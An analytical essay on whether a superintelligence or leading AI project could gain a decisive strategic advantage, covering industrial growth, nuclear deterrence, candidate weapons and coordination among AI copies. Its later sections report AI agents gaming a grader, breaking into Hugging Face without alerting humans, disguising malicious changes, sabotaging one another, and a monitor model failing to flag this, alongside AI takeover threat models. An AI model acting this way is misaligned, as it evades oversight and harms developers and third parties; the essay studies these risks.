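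In the final stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, machines work at the scale of atoms, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks. They base this doubling time partly on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is weak because flies grow from food that other organisms have made, whereas robots depend on equipment that also has to be built, such as chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar describe their note as rough, and warn that one slow-improving kind of equipment could hold back everything else. Chip plants are an obvious candidate, since robots need chips.

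Binder reaches a similar starting speed by a more careful method. He uses official tables showing what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries in an economy can grow together without any running short of supplies. He finds that if machines did all the work, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

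Growth would be much slower in the first few years, because today's economy makes few of the machines that rapid growth requires. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. A state that built a superintelligence and went to war within two years would therefore have to fight mainly with the factories and power stations it already had.

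Binder answers several objections. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, assuming that workers who lose other jobs can learn the remaining tasks. Raw materials would not stop growth either, he argues, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out, however, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. Governments could ban the robots, but any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build general AI and still win the industrial race that followed.

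Binder's most important assumption is that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate robots. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, including surgery and underwater construction, so the limit on robots has been poor control. This makes it plausible that better AI would soon produce capable robots. But the machines in his examples were often expensive and maintained by specialists, whereas an industrial explosion requires robots that can repair one another and keep working for years.

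In August 2026, according to Binder, AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. At those prices, a robot that could fully replace workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself within weeks. But few robots could work without human direction, and the machine tools needed to make more robots were scarce. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. A superintelligence that appeared now would still need people to run power stations, repair machines and deliver parts. Even if it were hostile, it would have good reason to cooperate with them until robots could do this work.

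## Could a superintelligence quickly build a decisive weapon?

A superintelligence without robots could still design weapons for people to build. To be decisive against a nuclear-armed state, a weapon would have to overcome that state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. A side with better tanks or aircraft might win every battle, but the losing side could still destroy the winner's cities.

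In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The stronger side usually won earlier wars between great powers, but in this auction a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

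*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue many opponents but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes that deterrence. As long as several countries have nuclear weapons, only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

Pimpale lists three ways to defeat deterrence. An attacker could leave the other side's leaders unable or unwilling to retaliate, destroy their weapons first, or make retaliation harmless through shelters or missile defence. For each candidate weapon, Pimpale proposes asking what materials it needs, how long it takes to build, whether it must stay secret and who could build it. The table gives rough answers for six candidates.

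| Candidate | Main needs | Time | Secrecy | Likely builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Satellites, underwater sensors, data analysis | Years for new sensors, less for analysis | Sensors are visible, analysis is not | Major power |
| Missile defence | Thousands of interceptors or more | Years | Hard to hide | Major power |
| Disabling command networks | Computers and knowledge of secret systems | Unclear | Essential | State, perhaps an AI |
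| Mass drones | Factories and a steady supply of parts | Months to years | Possible for small numbers | State or large company |
| Engineered disease | Laboratory and skilled staff | Unclear | Possible | State, perhaps a small group or an AI |
| Molecular machines | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps possible | Nobody at present |

### Submarines and mobile missiles

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, but finding them is still physically possible. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines well because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes radar satellites that look for a submarine's faint wake, and satellite lasers that could detect a submarine within 200 metres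 of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear weapons, explained to 80,000 Hours why they doubt this would work. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, most underwater drones have little endurance, and a defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where their own ships, aircraft and attack submarines can threaten the hunters (Stefanick 2025). Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could move missile submarines into large lakes like Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

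Mobile missiles travel on large trucks and hide in tunnels or under bridges. Searching satellite images for them is the kind of task AI does well. The missiles' owners can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* notes that new technologies might help countries hide their own forces as well as find those of others (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024).

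Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see millions of new ocean sensors and have time to respond, but might not notice that a country had become much better at interpreting data it already collected. A sudden advantage is therefore more likely to come from analysis than from new equipment, and to threaten trucks more than submarines.

### Missile defence and command networks

Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China arrive in less than half an hour, travelling through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. Interceptors can hit them, but not reliably. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to deploy thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Orbiting interceptors keep moving, so at any moment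 most would be too far from a given launch site to help.

The other side also has ways round such a shield. Cheap decoys can use up interceptors, and hypersonic missiles can change course. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Fearon adds that a frightened country might smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance.

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American command system is made up of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter for retaliating after its leaders are dead.

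Many of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says AI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap. Pimpale cites Stuxnet, a computer virus that reached isolated machines, as a counterexample. But an attacker can't test a virus on the real command network without risking discovery, so it can't know whether the virus will work. Even Pimpale expects such attacks to delay retaliation by minutes and doubts they could prevent it.

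An AI might also brainwash or blackmail leaders into not retaliating. Fearon admits he has no answer to this, though he considers near-universal mind control fanciful. A president who relied on an AI adviser in a crisis might be easier to manipulate than the public, but an attacker would have to control that adviser in advance and hope that nobody else influenced the decision.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

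Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and a surprise attack destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*<sup>300</sup>. If *p* is 99 per cent, three warheads survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need *p* to be 99.965 per cent.

Real failures would not be independent, because one submarine carries many warheads. Suppose the attack is certain to destroy everything except one submarine with 60 warheads, which has a 5 per cent chance of escaping. The average number of surviving warheads is again three, but the attack now has a 95 per cent chance of complete success, and if it fails, all 60 warheads survive. An attacker would therefore need to know how likely failures were to happen together, as well as how often they happened.

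Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) conclude in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that states are unlikely to attempt a disarming strike without near-certainty of success. A state cannot gain that certainty by rehearsing the attack. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on the output of a system that nobody had tested in a real war.

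Pimpale answers that missile defence could stop the few missiles that survive a disarming strike. If three missiles survive, each with one warhead, the defender could fire four interceptors at each, or 12 in total. With a 55 per cent chance of success per interceptor, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of stopping all three. But if each missile also releases nine convincing decoys, the defender has 30 objects to hit and needs 120 interceptors, far more than the United States has. A modest defence can make a disarming strike much more promising, but cheap decoys can undo most of that gain.

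Experts also disagree about how much retaliatory damage would deter an attacker. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, since the rest could still devastate the United States. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues against seeking nuclear superiority. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. The academic view seems right about a government at peace with no urgent reason to attack, but a government that believed nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept much worse odds.

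### Are countermeasures cheaper than weapons?

Fearon thinks a country without advanced AI would have many ways to keep its deterrent, because some limits will remain however capable AI becomes. AI could not break the laws of physics, or predict a general who chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private. Factories and armies would also have to make thousands of decisions before a brilliant design became a working force. Fearon says that people who respond to every proposed countermeasure by imagining an AI that defeats it are playing "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along.

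Pimpale replies that AI could reverse a military advantage by cutting costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the spending race. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the side building interceptors wins. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without fully superintelligent AI or progress in robotics.

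Pimpale's figures for two space-launch companies support only part of that tenfold reduction. Research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of their spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three if AI did all of that work for nothing. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that is possible, because production includes engineering and expensive components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But without robots, companies would still have to pay people to weld, assemble and launch.

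Fearon's argument also depends on which countermeasure the defender chooses. A defender might well spend more to build another silo than the attacker spends to destroy it, but nets over roads and dummy trucks cost very little. The attacker has to inspect or destroy each dummy, and AI doesn't make that less expensive. The argument is therefore strongest for mobile missiles. It is weaker for submarines, because a country can't quickly redesign them if an attacker learns to detect them.

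Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. That is quick for a military programme, but it would give rivals time to hide more weapons, keep more submarines at sea or sabotage the leader's AI. A much faster takeoff would shorten the research, but the leader would still have to build and launch the equipment.

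A country can make a disarming strike harder by letting junior officers launch missiles or by preparing to fire at the first warning, but both measures make an accidental war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear were unjustified.

### Drones and prepared defences

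Drones require no new physics, and AI could coordinate more of them than human pilots could. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in trucks near Russian air bases and launched them remotely. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports Ukraine's claim that the attack destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 planes in total. Cheap drones can therefore threaten part of a nuclear arsenal, but submarines at sea and missiles in hardened silos are much harder targets.

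Weisiger doubts that an AI could win a war quickly, even against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, and in his words, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". Germany's rapid conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, since French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had reacted faster. An AI might choose the best available gamble, but it could still fail.

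In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and nets. Weisiger expects any successful weapon to become the enemy's main target, so an army of AI-controlled machines would need constant replacements. Factory output would then limit its success. This argument is strong for two advanced armies with time to adapt, but weaker for an army that meets thousands of new drones in the first week of a war. Weisiger himself expects the gap between modern and outdated armies to grow.

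He also argues that military victory doesn't guarantee political control, since American forces failed to impose lasting governments of their choice in Afghanistan or Iraq. People who suspected a message was AI propaganda might resist more fiercely. This is a good objection to the idea that a conqueror could simply govern the world. It matters less under Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage, because stopping rivals from developing stronger technology may require controlling their laboratories and chip plants but not every town.

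### Engineered disease

Natural epidemics have killed tens of millions of people, so a biological weapon could kill on that scale. Making one would require a laboratory and practical skill as well as a design. Governments can respond with early detection, masks, cleaner indoor air and vaccines. AI could help them design the vaccines, but making and distributing enough doses would take time.

Disease is a poor weapon for a state that wants to rule others. It could spread to the attacker's own population, and Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make a pathogen hard to target. Disease also wouldn't destroy the victim's missiles. Submarine crews already at sea might not be infected, and surviving leaders could retaliate if they worked out who was responsible.

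Fearon worries more about terrorists, small groups and laboratory accidents, because the threat of retaliation offers less protection against them. Such an attack could bring a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense, but not a decisive one.

### Molecular machines

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a scenario in which an AI bypasses armies by building a molecular weapon. The AI designs proteins and gets an unwitting person to combine them in a laboratory. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds tougher machines from diamond-like carbon. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite living things as evidence that tiny self-copying factories are possible. They offer such scenarios as examples, and expect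 a real superintelligence to find something better.

Self-copying would make such a weapon quick to build. If each machine weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, one machine would need about 80 doublings to become a million tonnes of machines. At one doubling a day, that would take less than three months. Growth would slow sooner if the machines ran short of energy or materials, as bacteria do.

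The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected that the "fingers" needed to control every atom in a reaction would not all fit in the space available, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such fingers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, join amino acids without gripping each atom separately.

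In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley replied that such biological machines work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that mechanical devices could guide reactions without water. Smalley's first objections don't rule out machines that work like ribosomes, but his reply shows that such machines would still have to lead to hard ones that can build almost anything. Nobody has taken that step, though no known law of physics forbids it.

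In 2023 titotal reviewed research on building diamond-like structures in this way and found little of it. Most was theory and computer simulation, and laboratory work had not gone much beyond moving individual atoms on surfaces. titotal argued that an AI would need a great deal of experimental work to build the machines in Yudkowsky's story. Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments, but there is no evidence that it could reduce them to one secret attempt.

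Progress in protein design has made the first stage of this scenario more plausible. In 1981, when Drexler proposed designed proteins as a first step, nobody could reliably design one to fold into a chosen shape. AI now does this routinely. A success rate of about one in nine, like GPT-6.2's, would be enough for a project that could test each part separately. If it tested 60 candidates for each of 20 parts, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding a working design for every part.

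But a protein that attaches to a target is much simpler than a factory, whose parts would have to work together in the right order, survive outside a laboratory and produce materials that no living cell makes. Better protein design brings advanced biological machines, including some dangerous ones, closer, but it provides little evidence about diamond-like machines that copy themselves in the open air. Companies that make genetic material can screen orders for known dangers, though an entirely new design might not resemble anything on their lists.

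### An attacker without cities

Most of the sceptics assume the attacker is a government with a population to protect. Fearon says he has no considered view about AI systems that pursue their own aims. Rendall and colleagues call an analysis that ignores a possible loss of control "drastically incomplete", because an escaped AI might itself end up in charge.

An AI with no attachment to any country would not fear losing cities. If copies of it ran in a thousand data centres, three surviving warheads could destroy only three of those sites, which might not deter it at all. It would then no longer need to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead, so the strongest argument against a disarming strike would be much weaker.

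A lone AI would also have no missiles, satellites or submarines of its own, so it would first have to take over someone else's. It would have to defeat every nuclear power, not just one rival. For such an attacker, disease or molecular machines would make more sense than a disarming strike, because governments can't retaliate against an enemy they haven't identified. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects states from one another much better than it would protect them from a hidden AI.

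The AI would still have something to lose. As long as it depended on human workers, a disease that killed most of humanity might also shut it down. Governments could also threaten its data centres, and Hendrycks and his co-authors describe AI projects as relatively easy to sabotage. To carry out that threat, governments would need to know where the AI was running and might have to destroy data centres in their own countries.

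## Would many copies of one AI act together?

A lone AI would struggle to defeat every nuclear power, but one program can run in thousands of data centres at once. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered this possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that enough copies working together could overpower humanity, even if each were no better than a skilled person at remote work.

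### How many copies?

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that train a system can afterwards run many copies of it. Karnofsky, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> elementary calculations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers.

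The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which is 2,000 times fewer. The same division gives only about 160,000 copies for a year. But a company can run copies on all its computers, so it isn't limited to the amount of computing that one training run used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates each H100 at nearly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. If each copy needs as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, that is enough for 34 million copies at once, or about 10 million if the chips reach 30 per cent of their rated speed.

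Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated the number at about 7 million in October 2025, counting only tasks AI could already do. A second method, based on the computing power of a human brain, gave about 100,000. The two estimates differ 70-fold, so neither is precise, but both are rising quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the computers being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

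An owner might prefer fewer, better copies. Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that some of the computing power can go into training larger systems rather than running more copies. Copies can also run faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, which would give them as much thinking time as 50 million people.

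### What copies could do that people cannot

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy whose workers are emulations of human brains. An employer can train one emulation and then copy it thousands of times, skills and memories included. Copies of the same person form clans, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly imagined copies of one AI executive overseeing every part of a business and then pooling what they had learned.

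When an experienced employee leaves a human company, much of their knowledge goes with them, but a firm staffed by copies of one AI could replace a lost worker within minutes from a saved copy. If the copies all wanted the same outcome, they would also lack the career motive that may lead human managers to hide bad news or favour their own departments.

Copies could also predict one another. Suppose two agents are each considering a risky plan that fails unless both take part. Strangers might hold back for fear of acting alone, but two exact copies with the same information will make the same choice, so neither has to worry about this.

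Agents that make the same choice can still work against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk to each other, yet they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

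Today's copies also lack the shared memory that Hanson and Patel had in mind. They usually keep separate records of their work and communicate in text, much as people do. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent.

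### Same model, different instructions

Two copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but their goals in a particular job also depend on their instructions. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to lock one another out of the computer and plant malicious programs.

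Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of conflicts ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had shut out the rest. Newer models are better at making peace, but copies still fought despite having the same weights. Copies working for rival companies or armies would have much stronger reasons to oppose one another, unless training had given them all an aim that they put above their instructions.

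Divided loyalties can also waste effort without open conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64 per cent. Many team members did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

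Simple changes often closed the gap between the teams and the single agent. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they had a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. In a second setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. These teams seem to have lacked good procedures more than the ability to cooperate.

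### Teams with a common goal

Agents can also fail together when they all have the same task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

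The teams' software missed more sick patients than the single agent's software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

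Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis result on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer finished its own part, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole system or repair the harm they found. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

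This finding has two opposite implications for takeover. A group of agents might cause harm that none of them would cause alone, so tests of single agents can be falsely reassuring. But a group trying to seize power would also need somebody to check that the parts of the plan fit together.

### The agents of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not provide a way in. An agent stuck on one of these tasks discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a software store they all used.

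METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to get passing marks. They soon worked out the secret codes that served as proof of a successful break-in, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. So hundreds of them looked for a way to fool the grader. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's computers, about 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

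Some of the advantages that Hanson and Patel predicted appeared without anyone planning them. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time left, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents invented rules for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the group. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

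No agent alerted a human, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting one. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first obeyed. More often, agents carried on because their peers were doing the same.

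This is the clearest evidence so far that copies can work together against their developer's wishes, but it is weaker evidence that all copies of a model would do so. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board therefore attracted willing members, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined it. Those that did join had similar tasks, so one good trick would have helped them all. OpenAI also believes that training the agents to work under a coordinating agent had made them more deferential.

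### Shared mistakes

The July agents' campaign rested on the false belief that a grader read their records. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. Hundreds of them worked for days without discovering this.

Copies of one AI are more likely than people in a group to make the same mistake. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led most of the agents to crowd onto the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44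 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

Copies could avoid crowding into the same choice by choosing at random, but they would first have to notice the problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents that saw the same record of an earlier success all made the same choice in each of 24 trials. In a conflict, an opponent who could predict one copy could predict many. A trick like the one that beat the Go program KataGo might also work against every copy at once.

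### AI systems as checks on one another

Drexler has argued since 2019 that people could use powerful AI safely by dividing work among different systems and having them check one another. A conspiracy is fragile if any member can expose it. Suppose a plot works only if 20 systems all keep quiet, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 36 per cent if they decide independently, but 95 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike.

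Drexler's proposal therefore depends on how different the systems are. Kokotajlo doubts they will differ much. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if up to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Karnofsky points out that a balance of power between companies would not help if their AI systems sided with one another against people. The July incident doesn't show that they would, because all the agents METR identified came from OpenAI. No comparable case has shown systems from rival developers forming a coalition.

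METR's investigation illustrates why it is hard to use similar systems as checks. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. Anderson recommends always monitoring a model with a different one, ideally from a different family.

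### A population compared with a single system

A coordinated population of AI copies could do ordinary work in thousands of companies and government offices while it prepared to act. It would not need to break in, because people would already have given it access. It could also try many approaches at once and survive the loss of any one computer. But it might still be unable to solve a problem that required greater intelligence, and coordination doesn't always make copies more efficient. When Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws together, they found about as many per unit of computing as agents working separately in the same parts of the code.

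A population that has to communicate is easier to detect than a single system that can plan without sending messages. Heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused the shared software store to fail on 4 July, several days before the main attack. OpenAI investigated and erased the messages, but newly launched agents had set up another message board by 8 July. Monitoring messages would also miss some coordination. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list, even without a private channel.

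Unlike a single system, a population of AIs can survive if its owners find one member and shut it down, but its members may quarrel, leave vital work undone or all fall for the same trick. It may also depend on a few coordinators. Early on 12 July, a large batch of the OpenAI agents stopped running at the same time, for unknown reasons. All eleven main coordinators that METR identified had stopped by then, and the attack faded.

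Some of these weaknesses may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on clever instructions. Anthropic's newer models already settle conflicts better than its older ones. A government or company that commands the copies would also have an easier task than a secret alliance of AI systems, because it can give them one goal, appoint a lead and let them communicate openly.

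## How large a lead would be needed, and would it last?

To hold a decisive strategic advantage, a state, a company or a single AI has to be well ahead of its strongest competitor. A government that has ten million copies of an AI gains little if its main rival has nine million copies of one just as good. Only an alliance of AI systems from all the leading developers could hold a decisive advantage without a lead.

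Bostrom's comparison with historical races suggests that in a takeoff of days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before its nearest rival began. Grace's summary of his argument adds that even if the two takeoffs overlapped, the leader might pull far ahead, because progress would speed up towards the end.

Suppose that *t* months into a takeoff, a project's capability is 12/(12 − *t*) times what it was at the start, and that a rival follows the same path one month later. After six months the leader is only 17 per cent more capable than the rival. After eleven and a half months it is three times as capable, and three days before the end of the twelfth month it is eleven times as capable. The rival is still only a month behind, which might give the leader long enough to break into a great many computers but is far too short to build a factory.

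Grace also gave a reason to doubt that one project would speed up alone. Until an AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, most of its improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the extreme alternative, in which China is six months ahead one evening and has fusion power and starships by the next morning. The essay treats such stories sceptically because computing power often limits AI progress today.

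### Ideas and clock time

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could also produce a decisive advantage. He thought that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he gave the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910 with all its factories, about a 90 per cent chance of beating the rest of the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent, and leads of that length are common in technology. He put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

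Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them, and it can use its own hoard as well as everything public. The project with the most secrets therefore knows more than any other, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected the secrets to last, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not work ten times faster even if research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb.

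His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains what was wrong with this. He had confused an ideas lead, counted in discoveries that rivals lack, with a clock-time lead, counted in the time rivals need to catch up. An example with numbers shows the difference:

- At first, a project learns about 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 secret ideas that its rival lacks. The rival is three years behind.
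- AI then speeds up research everywhere about tenfold. Each year the public learns 900 new ideas, the leader finds another 100 in secret and the rival finds 50. The rival now learns 950 ideas a year, so it could make up the 300 in just under four months.
- Two years later the leader is 400 ideas ahead, which is more than before, but the rival could make that up in five months. At this pace the leader would need about 51 years to rebuild a three-year lead.

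If every project kept all its research to itself, the leader's head start would stay the same length of time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars forward and so reduces the time between them.

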